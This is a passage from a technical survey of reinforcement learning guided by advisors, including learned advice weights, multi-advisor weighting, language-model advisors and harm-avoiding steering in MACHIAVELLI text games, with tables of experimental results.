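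Uchendu and colleagues prove that without advice, simple exploration can need an amount of experience that grows exponentially with the length of the task. They also prove that with a suitable advisor, the amount a simplified version of their method needs grows only polynomially. The advisor has to visit the states that the best policy visits, but it may choose the wrong action there. The guarantee doesn't apply if the best route runs through a side aisle that the advisor never enters.

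They also show why the designer can't simply start the agent as a copy of the advisor. When they tried this with an actor-critic learner, the untrained critic's poor estimates made the agent forget the good policy it had copied. Jump-Start RL significantly outperformed existing imitation and reinforcement learning methods on simulated robot tasks, especially when experience was scarce. However, *Rocket Landing Control with Random Annealing Jump Start Reinforcement Learning* (2024) stresses that the method depends heavily on how the designer sets h, because h determines the states from which the agent learns.

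### Learning the advisor's share

With Jump-Start, the designer still has to choose a performance threshold and a sequence of values for h. *Adaptive Expert Guidance for Efficient On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Affinita, Xu and colleagues, 2026) instead trains the advice weight by policy gradient, as if it were another parameter of the policy.

Each attempt consists of blocks of k steps, usually 100. At the start of each block, a biased coin toss gives control of the whole block to the advisor with probability w or to the agent with probability 1 − w. The weight w starts at 0.5 and cannot exceed 0.7, so the agent always has at least a 30% chance of controlling a block.

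After each block, the agent calculates the block's *advantage*, which is the reward earned during the block, plus the discounted estimated value of the block's final state, minus the estimated value of its first state. A positive advantage means the block went better than expected. The policy-gradient rule multiplies the advantage by the derivative of the log-probability of the coin toss's outcome with respect to w. That derivative is 1/w when the advisor won the toss and −1/(1−w) when the agent won.

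Let A_E be the average advantage of the advisor's blocks and A_L that of the agent's. The advisor runs a share w of the blocks, so the average gradient for one block is

w × (1/w) × A_E + (1−w) × [−1/(1−w)] × A_L = A_E − A_L

With w = 0.25, A_E = 3 and A_L = −1, the gradient is 4, and w rises. Once the agent's blocks have better results than the advisor's, the gradient turns negative and w falls. The comparison is fair because the coin flip doesn't depend on the state, so both sets of blocks start from the same mix of states. The formula doesn't contain the advisor's action probabilities, so any program that returns an action can serve as the advisor.

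The agent updates its own policy with the ordinary policy gradient, using only the blocks in which it drew its actions from π_L. This avoids the drift that advised actions would cause without a correction. However, the value estimates are based on the advisor running a share w of later blocks, so early in training the agent may learn to leave difficult stretches to the advisor. This dependence should fade as w approaches zero.

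### Why the blocks are long

If the coin decided every step separately, the return after one advised move would depend mostly on the hundreds of moves that followed, some from the advisor and some from the agent. The noise from those later moves would hide the effect of the first. Affinita and colleagues measured this with a signal-to-noise ratio, d(k), the average lead of the advisor's blocks divided by the standard deviation of the block advantages. It was close to zero or negative at k = 1 and rose with k on every task they measured.

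Longer blocks also mean fewer comparisons. A batch of M steps contains M/k blocks, and averaging over them multiplies the signal-to-noise ratio by √(M/k). So for a fixed amount of experience, the best length k maximises d(k)/√k. Increasing the length from 100 steps to 400 gives a quarter as many blocks, so it helps only if d more than doubles. The best lengths fell between about 75 and 300 steps. For a set of small grid puzzles, the researchers used blocks of 30 steps.

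### Why advice needs a price

Once the agent has become as good as the advisor, A_E − A_L is zero and w stops changing. The advisor could keep half of the blocks indefinitely, and the agent might never learn to do better. Affinita and colleagues therefore subtract a price from the gradient for w:

A_E − A_L − cσ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the block advantages in the current batch, and c is 0.3 in all the main experiments. (The full gradient also sums the first two terms, with discounting, over the blocks of an attempt.) If σ is 5 points, the advisor has to lead by more than 1.5 points to gain influence. Multiplying every reward by 100 also multiplies σ by 100, so the designer doesn't have to adjust c to the scale of the rewards.

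With c = 0, w was still above zero at the end of training on 13 of 25 tasks, which held the agent at about the advisor's level. Withdrawal came on average after 17.4 million of the 20 million training steps. With c = 3, it came after 0.6 million, often before the advice had helped much. Returns were highest with c = 0.3. Withdrawal is permanent because once an advisor has no blocks, there is no way to tell whether it has become useful again.

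### Learning from the advisor's blocks

At w = 0.5, half of the experience comes from the advisor, and the agent's own policy gradient does not use it. An *imitation term* uses this experience to raise the learned probability of every action the advisor took. It assigns each of those actions a fixed advantage, c_I, whether or not the action was good. The term no longer applies once the advisor is removed.

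Imitation made the largest difference where exploration was hard. On three tasks with a simulated humanoid, an agent with c_I at 0 or 0.01 stayed near zero return throughout training. With c_I at 1, an agent learning to spin an object with a finger stayed close to the advisor's level. Setting c_I to 0.1 worked best overall on the body-control tasks, but the grid puzzles used 1.0, so a designer may have to tune it. The imitation term does not affect w, because otherwise the agent could raise w just to get more blocks to imitate.

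### Results on 34 tasks

Affinita and colleagues tested the method on 25 DMControl tasks and nine MiniGrid puzzles. In DMControl, the agent controls simulated bodies that range from a pole on a cart to a humanoid. In the MiniGrid puzzles, it finds keys, opens doors or crosses lava, and gets a reward only at the end. They trained each method for 20 million steps, with five runs per task. The DMControl advisors were learned policies that reached about 60 per cent of the best final return on average. The MiniGrid advisor was a search program with added errors that reached about 70 per cent.

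All the methods used PPO as the learner. The fixed schedules lowered w from 1 to 0 over 1, 2.5 or 5 million steps and used the same blocks and imitation term. "Cloning, then PPO" first trained the agent to copy the advisor. Kickstarting penalised the agent for departing from the advisor's policy in the states the agent itself visited. The table gives the median number of steps, in millions, each method needed to reach 75 per cent of the best final return on a task, counting failures as 20 million. It also gives each method's average final return as a fraction of the best method's.

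| Method | DMControl, steps | DMControl, return | MiniGrid, steps | MiniGrid, return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned share | 4.8 | 0.957 | 7.8 | 0.960 |
| Jump-Start RL | 5.6 | 0.908 | 7.9 | 0.835 |
| Cloning, then PPO | 6.1 | 0.901 | 4.3 | 0.649 |
| Fixed schedule, 1 million | 7.0 | 0.841 | 8.7 | 0.771 |
| Fixed schedule, 2.5 million | 6.2 | 0.829 | 9.1 | 0.906 |
| Fixed schedule, 5 million | 8.7 | 0.843 | 12.4 | 0.907 |
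| Kickstarting | 9.1 | 0.794 | 16.7 | 0.775 |
| PPO alone | 10.1 | 0.784 | 20.0 | 0.336 |

On DMControl, the median speed-up over PPO alone was 2.55. The learned share was the fastest method on 16 of the 25 tasks, though PPO alone was slightly faster than it on three. The speed-up does not count the experience used to train the advisors. That is reasonable for a designer who already has a rule or an old policy, but not for one who would have to train an advisor first.

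Cloning was the quickest method on MiniGrid when the advisor's demonstrations covered most of the puzzle. On two of the larger puzzles it ended with no reward, because the copied policy failed in states missing from the demonstrations. The learned share had the highest or joint highest final return on seven of the nine puzzles. Its worst result was on a lava crossing, where the advisor earned only 0.15 of a possible 1. The learned share finished at 0.42 on that puzzle, while the 2.5-million-step schedule reached 0.64.

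The fixed schedules did serious harm in a task where a humanoid has to stand up. All three ended at about 35, while PPO alone scored 936 and the learned share 993. This comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of learning the share, because the schedules began with the advisor in full control and the learned share began at 0.5. Jump-Start RL was also at some disadvantage, since its designers meant it mainly for value learners and Affinita and colleagues had to adapt it to PPO.

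### Worse advisors and an advisor that always fails

To test whether withdrawal depends on the quality of the advice, the researchers varied only the advisor on one task, swinging up a pole on a cart. The advisor was a planner with a model of the cart and pole. With an exact model, w reached zero after 9.8 million steps. When the model's masses were 90 per cent too low, w reached zero after 2.2 million steps, and smaller errors gave times between these two. Even with the worst planner, the agent performed better than PPO alone by the end of training, without being told that the planner was bad.

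The lake task tested an advisor that never succeeds. A point mass had to cross a frozen lake of 36 by 36 cells, a third of them holes, along a winding route of 123 cells. The only reward was at the goal. The ice turned the commanded push by 90 degrees 30 per cent of the time. The advisor planned the shortest route and ignored the slipping. That route ran close to the holes, so the advisor always fell in before reaching the goal.

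| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Learned share | 98.5% |
| Jump-Start RL | 27.6% |
| Kickstarting | 3.7% |
| Cloning, then PPO | 0% |
| PPO alone | 0% |

The advisor gave roughly the right direction, so the agent only needed to learn to keep away from the edges. Alternating blocks let the agent correct the advisor's course partway. The price formula probably also helped. Until the agent finds a reward, all advantages are close to zero, and so is σ, which leaves little pressure to withdraw the advisor. The researchers tested only one map and did not repeat the test without imitation or the price, so the contribution of each part is unknown.

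The learned share, w, is one number for the whole task. For the warehouse robot, it would reflect how well the designer's rule performs on average, even if the rule is excellent in the main aisles and useless near the loading bay.

### Learning weights for several advisors

A designer with several rules also has to decide how much to trust each one. The following methods average the advisors or choose between them, which limits the double counting that multiplication can cause.

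*Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Experts* (Gimelfarb, Sanner and Lee, 2018) judges advisors by how well they predict returns. Each advisor i supplies a potential Φ_i(s), which serves as its estimate of the return from state s. The agent computes ordinary potential-based bonuses from a weighted average of the potentials, so the advice enters as reward. After each attempt, the agent compares the observed returns with the predictions. The evidence e_i for advisor i is the height, at the observed return, of a bell curve centred on that advisor's prediction.

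The agent stores its beliefs about the weights as a Dirichlet distribution, which has one positive number α_i per advisor. An advisor's expected weight is α_i divided by the sum of these numbers, α₀. After a new observation, it becomes

α_i(e_i + S) / [S(α₀ + 1)], where S = Σ_j e_jα_j

Suppose two advisors start with α = (1, 1), and the evidence is 0.3 for the first and 0.1 for the second. Then S = 0.4, and the weights move from 0.5 each to about 0.58 and 0.42. The exact distribution is too complicated to keep, so after each update the agent replaces it with a Dirichlet distribution that has the same averages.

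Because the bonuses are potential-based, the best policy stays the same whichever advisor the agent trusts. In a small grid task, the researchers supplied five potentials: the optimal values, a good approximation, zeros, random numbers and the optimal values with their signs reversed. The agent gave most of the weight to the optimal values and learned nearly as fast as with those values alone. But early returns reflect the agent's own mistakes, so an accurate advisor could look wrong in a harder task. The project's code page, *bayesian reward shaping* (Gimelfarb, Sanner and Lee, 2018), lists a later fix for a "critical error" in the order of the steps that update the weights. If the published experiments used the faulty code, someone should repeat them.

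*Expert orchestration* gives each advisor a separate weight in every state. Mignacco, Jonckheere and Stoltz (2025), in *Online Matching via Reinforcement Learning*, estimate how much the return would change if advisor i chose the next action and the current mixture chose all later ones. They add up these estimated advantages over successive updates. If G_i(s) is the total for advisor i in state s, one version of their rule sets

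weight of advisor i in state s ∝ exp(ηG_i(s))

where η controls how quickly the weights respond. With η = 0.5 and totals of 4, 0 and −2, the weights are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04.

Mignacco and colleagues bound the average shortfall from the best possible mixture of the advisors. With K advisors and T updates, a suitable η gives a bound of about

ε/(1−γ) + √(ln K / T)/(1−γ)²

where ε is the largest systematic error in the estimated advantages. With four advisors, γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the highest possible return is 10. The second term is about 1.2 after 10,000 updates and 0.12 after a million. The first term doesn't shrink with more updates unless the estimates improve, and an error of 0.05 adds 0.5.

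They tested the method on a simulated organ exchange with four blood types, three levels of urgency and 27 possible actions. One advisor served the longest queue, and another made the match with the highest immediate reward. Combining the two worked better than using either alone. With a larger set of advisors, the agent quickly did as well as the best one, while agents that learned directly over the 27 actions improved at first and then stalled. The results are again learning curves with few numbers.

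The bound compares the agent with the best mixture of its advisors, so it doesn't guarantee better performance than that mixture can achieve. If every advisor sends the robot straight on at a junction where it should turn left, no weighting of the advisors will make it turn.

*Policy Improvement via Imitation of Multiple Oracles* (2020) introduces MAMBA, a method that can choose actions none of its advisors recommend. It estimates the return that each advisor would earn from a state and takes the highest estimate as that state's value. The agent then learns to choose actions that lead to states with high values. Suppose going straight takes a robot to a junction where its two advisors would earn 6 and 3 points, and turning left takes it to one where they would earn 2 and 8. With γ = 0.9, going straight is worth 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 and turning left is worth 0.9 × 8 = 7.2. The robot turns left, even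 if both advisors would go straight.

If the value estimates are exact, a policy that improves on this baseline is at least as good as every advisor in every state. In experiments, MAMBA used several weak advisors to learn significantly faster than direct policy-gradient learning. But it needs a lot of experience to estimate every advisor's value, and its baseline is poor if all the advisors are poor. *Blending Imitation and Reinforcement Learning for Robust Policy Improvement* (2023) addresses the poor baseline by adding the agent's own policy to the set. The agent can then improve on its own policy in the states where that policy has the highest estimated value, so the advisors lose their influence one state at a time.

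## Using a language model as the advisor

A designer who cannot write a rule for every situation can ask a language model for advice. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Given a description of the warehouse and the robot's position, it can recommend a move in states that no hand-written rule covers. *The Evolving Landscape of LLM- and VLM-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Schoepp, Jafaripour and colleagues, 2025) sorts earlier uses of such models into three roles: choosing actions, planning subgoals and supplying the reward. It lists advice about actions as an open problem.

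A language model can give a wrong answer with high confidence. It also tends to repeat a mistake when it receives the same question again, so asking twice adds little evidence. Language models can also be slow. In *Large Language Model Integration with Reinforcement Learning to Augment Decision-Making* (Tholl, Rivest and colleagues, 2025), the model took about 3.69 seconds per new answer on a high-end graphics processor, while the learning agent chose an action in milliseconds. At that speed, asking the model at each of 500,000 training steps would take three weeks.

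The designer can avoid most of this cost by having the model write an advice program once, before learning starts, instead of asking it questions while the agent learns. The experiments below used models ranging from BERT, from 2018, to Claude Sonnet 5.5. Their findings about how an agent combines advice with learning may be more likely to hold for other models than their findings about what a model knows.

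### A program written once

In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations*, Kadkol and Wong (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5.5 write advisors in RLang, a small programming language for giving a learning agent knowledge about its task. An RLang advisor contains features, which compute conditions such as "a key is directly ahead", and a policy, which uses if-then rules to choose an action based on those conditions. The prompt contained the language's documentation, example programs, the goal of the task, the available observations and actions, and sometimes a strategy in plain English.

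The tasks were four MiniGrid puzzles. In Empty, the agent crosses a room. In Unlock, it fetches a key and opens a door. UnlockPickup adds a box in the next room, and BlockedUnlockPickup adds an obstacle in front of the door.

The researchers watched each program run and, if it failed, described the fault in plain English and asked for a new version. The program for Empty needed no corrections, and the one for BlockedUnlockPickup needed about six. The designer therefore doesn't have to write the code, but still has to recognise bad behaviour. Some programs that were given only the 7-by-7 area in front of the agent made it go in circles or alternate between the same few moves. The designer can also find such faults by reading the code. In the condensed listing for Unlock, the program tries to open any locked door directly ahead without checking that the agent holds the key, so an agent that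 reached the door before the key would keep trying to open it for ever.

The learner was a DQN. With probability ε/2 it followed the program, with probability ε/2 it took a random action, and otherwise it took the action with the highest estimated value. This is a mixture in which the advice is a directive with weight w = ε/2. Since ε fell from 0.5 to 0.05 over the first fifth of training, w fell from 0.25 to 0.025 and then stayed there.

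Kadkol and Wong also used the program to set the agent's starting values, in two ways. The first was to train the Q-network on the program's successful runs. On the three puzzles with keys and doors, this gave the agent a clear early lead over an unadvised DQN, which earned almost nothing for most of training. But the network also learned to prefer the program's actions, including the wrong ones.

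The second way, called *value warmstart*, has four steps:

1. Train a network to imitate the program, using only what the agent can observe.
2. Run the imitator and record the return that follows each observation, in failed attempts as well as successful ones.
3. Fit a function V that predicts those returns.
4. Set Q(s,a) = V(s) for every action a.

The agent then starts with an estimate of which states are promising but no preference among actions. Wiewiora's result, described earlier, implies that a Q-learner with a table of values would learn exactly as if it received potential-based bonuses with Φ = V, so the designer doesn't have to write a potential function.

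To test this method with faulty advice, Kadkol and Wong took a perfect program for UnlockPickup and replaced one or two of its eight sub-skills with random moves. The table shows the results for one missing sub-skill, averaged over five runs. The unadvised agent stayed near zero throughout.

| Sub-skill replaced | Return of the program alone | Return of the advised agent |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up the key, or opening the door | 0.88 | About 0.9 after 0.5 million steps |
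| Going to the door | 0.56 | Similar, after a short delay |
| Finding the box | 0.2 | Similar, but only near the end of training |

When two sub-skills were missing, most agents still reached a high return within 1 to 1.5 million steps. The slowest agent, which had no help reaching the door or the box, levelled off at a return of about 0.6.

Agents that had learned the program's actions did much worse. Their returns started high, fell almost to zero between 0.5 and 1 million steps, and recovered to only 0.4–0.7 by 2 million steps when one sub-skill was missing. Both groups explored with the same faulty programs, so the gap comes from the starting values, not from information supplied by Claude Sonnet 5.5.

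The test was mild in two ways. The program had access to the whole grid and to ready-made functions such as "go to the key", so it did not have to work out navigation. Also, random moves sometimes succeed by luck, whereas a wrong rule fails the same way every time. The researchers also wrote three programs by hand to imitate the range of quality they had seen from the model. On UnlockPickup, an agent started from the worst program's actions levelled off near 0.1, while agents started from the better two began at 0.3 to 0.4 and improved steadily. The researchers did not try value warmstart with these programs.

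### Weighting each answer by the model's uncertainty

When the agent asks questions during learning, it can give less weight to answers about which the model is unsure. Shoaeinaeini and Harrison (2024), in *Guiding Reinforcement Learning Using Uncertainty-Aware Large Language Models*, proposed a way to do this because language models are often overconfident. Bhatta, Dangol and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware LLM-Guided Policy Shaping for Sparse-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, developed it into a system called ULPS, which works as follows at each step:

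1. Describe the state in words and pass the text through BERT with a random tenth of its internal units switched off, a technique called *dropout*.
2. Repeat this eight times with different units off, and average the eight sets of action probabilities to get π_E.
3. Calculate the *entropy* of the average, H = −Σ_a π_E(a) log π_E(a). It is zero if one action has all the probability and highest if all actions are equally likely.
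4. Rescale the entropy to lie between 0 and 1: H_norm = (H − H_min)/(H_max − H_min).
5. Draw the action from (1 − H_norm)π_E + H_norm π_L.

The last line is the mixture rule with w = 1 − H_norm. With five actions, the entropy ranges from 0 to log 5. If BERT gives one action a probability of 0.9 and divides the rest equally, the advice weight is 0.71. If it gives two actions 0.5 each, the weight is still 0.57. That weight is the same whether every pass split its probability evenly between the two actions or half the passes strongly favored one and half the other.

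The formula handles BERT's errors better when BERT's confidence is low. If BERT gives a wrong action a probability of 0.99, the weight is 0.96, and the agent takes that action at least 94 per cent of the time. The formula doesn't depend on how much the agent has learned, so more training doesn't lower that minimum.

Bhatta and colleagues trained BERT on 21,500 examples from A\*, a standard route-planning algorithm, until it chose the planner's action 99.17 per cent of the time. The advisor therefore learned the task mainly from the planner. The researchers then ran 1,000 attempts of up to 50 steps on two sizes of UnlockPickup, with PPO as the learner. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded.

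| Method | 4 × 4 grid | 8 × 8 grid |
|---|---|---|
| ULPS | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| BERT without the repeated passes | 94.0% | 72.3% |
| Advice weight falling steadily from 1 to 0 | 74.9% | 0.1% |
| PPO alone | 5.9% | 0% |

These figures mainly show that BERT had already learned the task. The PPO agent updated its policy only after every 50 attempts. Since ULPS failed only once in 1,000 attempts on the small grid, at least 49 of the first 50 succeeded before the agent had learned anything. Bhatta and colleagues did not test the agent with BERT removed. The third row is also hard to explain, because BERT had almost full control in the early attempts of that schedule and should have succeeded many times on the large grid, but it succeeded only once. Every condition used a single random seed.

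The ablations show little benefit from running eight passes instead of four. Bhatta and colleagues tried three dropout rates with 4, 8 and 12 passes each. Eight of the nine combinations earned a total reward between 2,047 and 2,056. The ninth, with the lowest dropout rate and four passes, scored 599, which could be one unlucky run. At the dropout rate they chose, four passes scored 2,047.5 and eight scored 2,055.1.

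The repeated passes reduced overconfidence. The average gap between BERT's confidence and its accuracy was 0.20 with them and 0.33 without. The gap was smaller, at 0.14 to 0.15, in Shoaeinaeini and Harrison's earlier system. BERT agreed with its teacher less often in that system, in 90 to 93 per cent of states. Shoaeinaeini and Harrison also report that weighting by entropy worked better than a steadily falling weight, again with one fixed seed.

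### One recommended action or a full set of probabilities

Tholl and colleagues used a language model to train an agent that defends a simulated network of 13 computers against an intruder. At each step the agent picks a computer and an action to take on it, such as restoring or isolating it.

They first chose the combination method using a fully trained agent, not a language model, as the teacher. Adding the teacher's recommendation to the agent's observations did not work, because the agent never learned to connect the recommendation with the matching action. The best method combined a mask with an extra term in the learning objective. The mask multiplied the learned probability of every action except the recommended one by a factor that rose from near zero to 1. The extra term raised the learned probability of the recommended action. With the mask alone, performance dropped below that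 of an unadvised agent once the advice stopped.

The researchers then replaced the teacher with Cyber-Risk-Llama-8B, an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama with extra training on cybersecurity text. It had scored highest of four small models on 100 test questions, but with only 45.5 points out of 100. It also systematically favoured computers with "enterprise" in their names over the more important operational server, despite explicit instructions, and favoured whichever computers came first in the prompt. The researchers replaced the names with neutral labels, listed the computers in order of importance and added each one's distance from the server, so the final advice included a good deal of human knowledge.

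At first the language model recommended a single action. After 80 attempts of training only on these recommendations, an agent gave its most likely action a probability of 99.96 per cent and the next one 0.03 per cent. An agent that had trained without advice for 10,000 attempts gave its top two actions probabilities of 55 and 22 per cent. The advised agent had almost stopped exploring, so it could hardly improve on the advice.

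To avoid this, Tholl and colleagues extracted the model's probabilities for each valid action word and each computer's name, multiplied the probabilities for every action-computer pair and rescaled the results. If "restore" has a probability of 0.7 and host 4 has 0.8, restoring host 4 gets 0.56 before rescaling. The extra learning term then penalised the KL divergence between the agent's policy and this full distribution. The multiplication treats the choice of action and the choice of computer as independent. If the model splits its probability between restoring one computer and analysing another, the method also gives weight to restoring the second, even if the model would not have suggested that.

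The advice faded out by the 64th attempt. The table shows approximate average rewards over ten runs.

| Comparison | With | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Start of training: distribution advice against no advice | 55 | 25 |
| After the advice ended: full distribution against single action | 68 | 59 |

The agent advised with distributions reached a good policy about 4,500 attempts sooner than the unadvised agent, which caught up around attempt 4,800. Their final performance was similar, so the advice saved time without leaving a measurable bias. The gain from 59 to 68 comes from the form of the advice, since the model was the same in both conditions. The higher starting reward depends on what the model and its prompt contained. A designer can use this method only with a model whose word probabilities are accessible.

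### Deciding when a question is worth its cost

An agent's uncertainty is a poor guide to whether an answer will help, although asking only when it is uncertain could save queries. Suppose the warehouse robot enters a new aisle and estimates that going straight is worth 6 to 9 points and turning left 0 to 4. It is very uncertain about both values, but it would go straight wherever they fell within those ranges. At a familiar junction, where it is less uncertain and estimates the two moves at 5.0 and 5.1 points, a small correction could change its choice.

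The method in *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating* therefore has the agent estimate what an answer would be worth before it asks. The agent predicts the probability p(y) of each possible answer y, including an unusable one, and works out the action d(y) that it would take after each. The estimated gain is

Δ̂ = Σ_y p(y)Q(s, d(y)) − Q(s, a₀)

where a₀ is the action it would take without asking. In the full method, the values also allow for the effects of the answer on later steps. The agent follows an answer only if its own estimates rank the advised action at least as high as the action it had planned, and if the lowest plausible value of the advised action is within a set tolerance of the highest plausible value of any action.

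If a query costs c and the estimate could be wrong by up to β, the agent asks only when

Δ̂ − β ≥ c

Suppose the error in Δ̂ is at most β. When the agent asks, the true gain Δ is at least Δ̂ − β, which is at least c, so the query never loses value on average. When the agent does not ask, Δ is at most Δ̂ + β, which is less than c + 2β, so each missed opportunity loses less than 2β.

The bound holds only for the current decision and only if β is large enough. To find β, the researchers copied the simulator at sample states, ran it with and without an answer, and compared the measured gain with the estimate. The β that their proof requires came to 2.14, more than the agent could gain from any answer in these tasks, so an agent using it never asked. A β of about 0.002 to 0.003, taken from the typical size of the errors, was small enough to use. It covered the error in 97 per cent of all test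 cases but in only 47 per cent of those with a positive estimated gain, where the decision to ask matters. Fitting β separately for those cases raised the figure to 85 per cent, short of the 90 per cent target.

The main tests used two tasks from BabyAI, a set of grid puzzles with written instructions. In both tasks, the agent has to go to a named object. The advisors were Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, both small by current standards. The table gives results for the smaller model, averaged over 20 runs of 60 attempts.

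| When the agent asks | GoToObj, return | GoToObj, queries | GoToLocal, return | GoToLocal, queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.093 | 0 | 0.124 | 0 |
| Always | 0.056 | 3,408 | 0.054 | 3,413 |
| When uncertain | 0.087 | 557 | 0.111 | 585 |
| When the estimated gain exceeds the cost | 0.122 | 75 | 0.116 | 59 |

Asking the language model at every step did harm because its mistakes kept overriding an improving policy. The larger model hardly changed this, scoring 0.057 and 0.061. Value-based asking improved the return on GoToObj with both models and made no significant difference on GoToLocal.

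The gain on GoToObj came from making a suitable number of queries, and there is no good evidence that the value-based rule timed them well. Making the same number of queries at the start of training gave statistically indistinguishable results. The rule significantly outperformed random timing only on GoToObj with the smaller model. It also triggered queries when advice was useless, including about 60 on GoToLocal that brought no benefit and about 90 on another task that the agent could already solve.

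The way the agent treats the answers may explain this. In these experiments, an answer proposes an action but does not change the agent's value estimates. At the current step, it can therefore help only if the agent was about to take an action that its own estimates rank below another, as happens when it explores. Suppose the robot values going straight at 5 points and turning left at 4, is about to turn left to explore, and expects the model to say "straight" with probability 0.7. The estimated gain from asking is 0.7 points, but the robot could gain a full point without asking by going straight.

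The test for following an answer was no more successful at raising the return. When the researchers corrupted half of the answers, the agent still followed about 47 per cent of the wrong ones and rejected about a third of the right ones. Following every answer earned slightly more than using the test, by 0.022 on one task and 0.026 on the other. In a separate simulation of an advisor that repeats its errors, the test reduced the share of all queries in which the agent followed a wrong answer from 88 to 23 per cent, but raised the return only from 0.361 to 0.368.

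Raising the penalty for each query reduced the number of queries, as intended. On GoToObj, the agent queried the language model 4.16 times per attempt with no penalty, 0.56 times with a penalty of 0.01 and never with a penalty of 0.05.

### Asking in batches and storing the answers

If early questions work as well as carefully chosen ones, the designer can simply ask them in a few batches. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching RL Agents to Act Better*, did this with GPT-5, which accepts images as well as text. Their method, VARL, stops training three times to collect GPT-5's suggestions for the 500 most recent steps. It stores the suggestions and adds a term to the learning objective that raises their probability:

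10 × g × [−log π_L(s, a_E)]

Here a_E is the suggested action. The switch g is 0 if the agent's value estimates rank that action highest, and 1 otherwise. For continuous commands, g is 0 when the suggestion is close to the centre of the learned policy. Wu and colleagues added the switch because the agent's policy would otherwise concentrate on the suggested actions too quickly.

The switch has the unwanted side effect of leaving the pressure at full strength wherever the agent has correctly learned that a suggestion is wrong. This pressure ends when the term disappears altogether, which in most tasks happens after 30,000 of 500,000 steps.

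VARL used 1,500 samples in total. Two methods that had a model compare the agent's attempts and turned those comparisons into rewards used 250,000 and 640,000. VARL performed about as well as they did on two robot-arm tasks and better on a third, in which the arm sweeps a cube into a hole. The saving in queries would apply to any model because it comes from the method, but the quality of the suggestions depends on GPT-5.

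Reusing old answers is another way to save queries. In *Memory-Based Advantage Shaping for LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Nourzad and Joe-Wong (2026) store plans and subgoals from an unnamed language model in a graph, together with the agent's own successful attempts. The agent scores each new action by how well it matches a stored plan with a similar goal, and adds a fraction of that score to the action's advantage when it learns. It queries the model again only after finding nothing useful in the graph for several attempts in a row.

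On unfamiliar layouts of DoorKey, a MiniGrid puzzle with a locked door, their agent succeeded in 95.3 per cent of attempts, compared with 97.0 per cent for an agent trained under continuous supervision from a language model. The difference was not statistically significant.

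## Applying advice to an agent that is already trained

An advisor can also change the behaviour of an agent that is already trained. Suppose the warehouse robot has finished training, and its owner now wants it to keep away from the packing tables while people work there. The robot's rewards never covered this, so more practice with the same rewards won't teach it. Advice against routes near the tables has to stay in force for as long as the owner wants the new behaviour. The aim is now a lasting change in behaviour, which earlier counted as a fault, rather than faster learning. The main drawback is that the robot gives up some reward.

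### Games with labels for harm

Much of the evidence comes from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of 134 text games that Pan and colleagues published in 2023. The agent reads a scene, picks an action from a list and earns points as it progresses. The games contain more than 572,000 scenes, with labels for harmful behaviour. As *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) explains, the same action in the same scene always leads to the same next scene, so the next scene's labels can be used to score the action.

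The labels cover thirteen kinds of ethical violation, such as killing, stealing and deception. They also track the agent's power over the game's world and how often it makes other characters worse off. In one scene, the player stands over a wounded man and can either snap his neck or take his supplies and leave him alive. The first choice scores 1 for killing and 1 for physical harm, and the second scores 0 for killing and 0.3 for physical harm.

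### A penalty during training

Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021), in *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, introduced the "artificial conscience" on an earlier set of 25 text adventures. Harm often paid in these games: when experts played them through, 17.2 per cent of the actions that earned reward were immoral. The conscience is a language model that gives each action a harm score h. The agent then chooses using adjusted values:

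Q′(s,a) = Q(s,a) − p × 1[h(s,a) > θ]

Here 1[…] equals 1 if the score exceeds a threshold θ and 0 otherwise, and p is the penalty. This is value addition with a negative bonus. Hendrycks and colleagues set p to 10, large enough to ban flagged actions in practice. They also tried a penalty proportional to h, with no threshold. In another variant, they subtracted 0.5 from the reward for each flagged action.

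| Method | Harm per attempt | Share of game completed |
|---|---|---|
| No conscience | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Penalty above a threshold | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Penalty proportional to h | 2.42 | 3.08% |
| Deduction from reward | 2.15 | 3.68% |
| Penalty using the true labels | 0.13 | 3.52% |

The threshold version cut harm by 39 per cent with almost no loss of progress. (The paper's text gives 64 per cent, which doesn't match its results.) The threshold helps because it stops small differences in h between harmless actions from affecting the choice. However, every agent completed less than 4 per cent of its games, so the experiment shows little about how much avoiding harm would reduce progress later in a game.

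For MACHIAVELLI, Pan and colleagues scored immorality, power-seeking and harm to others' well-being separately and gave each score a weight. Because the penalties apply during training, the agent can look for routes that earn points without flagged actions.

### Averaging at the moment of choice

Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, leave the trained agent as it is and change only how it picks an action. They train one classifier for each kind of harm, using games outside the test set. Classifier i gives action a a raw score C_i(a), which is higher the more likely the action is to involve that harm. The advice policy averages over N classifiers, and the agent then applies the mixture rule:

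π_E(a) = (1/N) Σ_i softmax(s_i C_i(a))

π(a) = (1 − w)π_L(a) + wπ_E(a)

The sign s_i is −1 to avoid a harm and +1 to seek it. The learned policy π_L is a softmax over the agent's values.

Mujtaba and colleagues credit this average to Griffith and colleagues, who instead multiplied the two policies. Unlike a product, a mixture with w below 1 does not let the advice completely rule out a harmful action.

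### Results on ten games

Mujtaba and colleagues picked ten test games that covered the ten most common violations. They trained a separate agent on each game for 50,000 steps and averaged the results of ten playthroughs. The table shows points as a percentage of those available, and violations relative to random play, which is set to 100. The mixture, classifier and true-label rows average several agents, each steered away from one kind of harm.

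| Agent | Points | All violations |
|---|---|---|
| Random play | 11.98 | 100 |
| Trained for points only | 29.67 | 162 |
| Trained with the penalty | 27.65 | 106 |
| Mixture, w = 0.2 | 19.2 | 106 |
| Mixture, w = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100 |
| Mixture, w = 0.8 | 13.0 | 96 |
| Classifiers alone, w = 1 | 11.9 | 95 |
| True labels alone | 13.1 | 82 |

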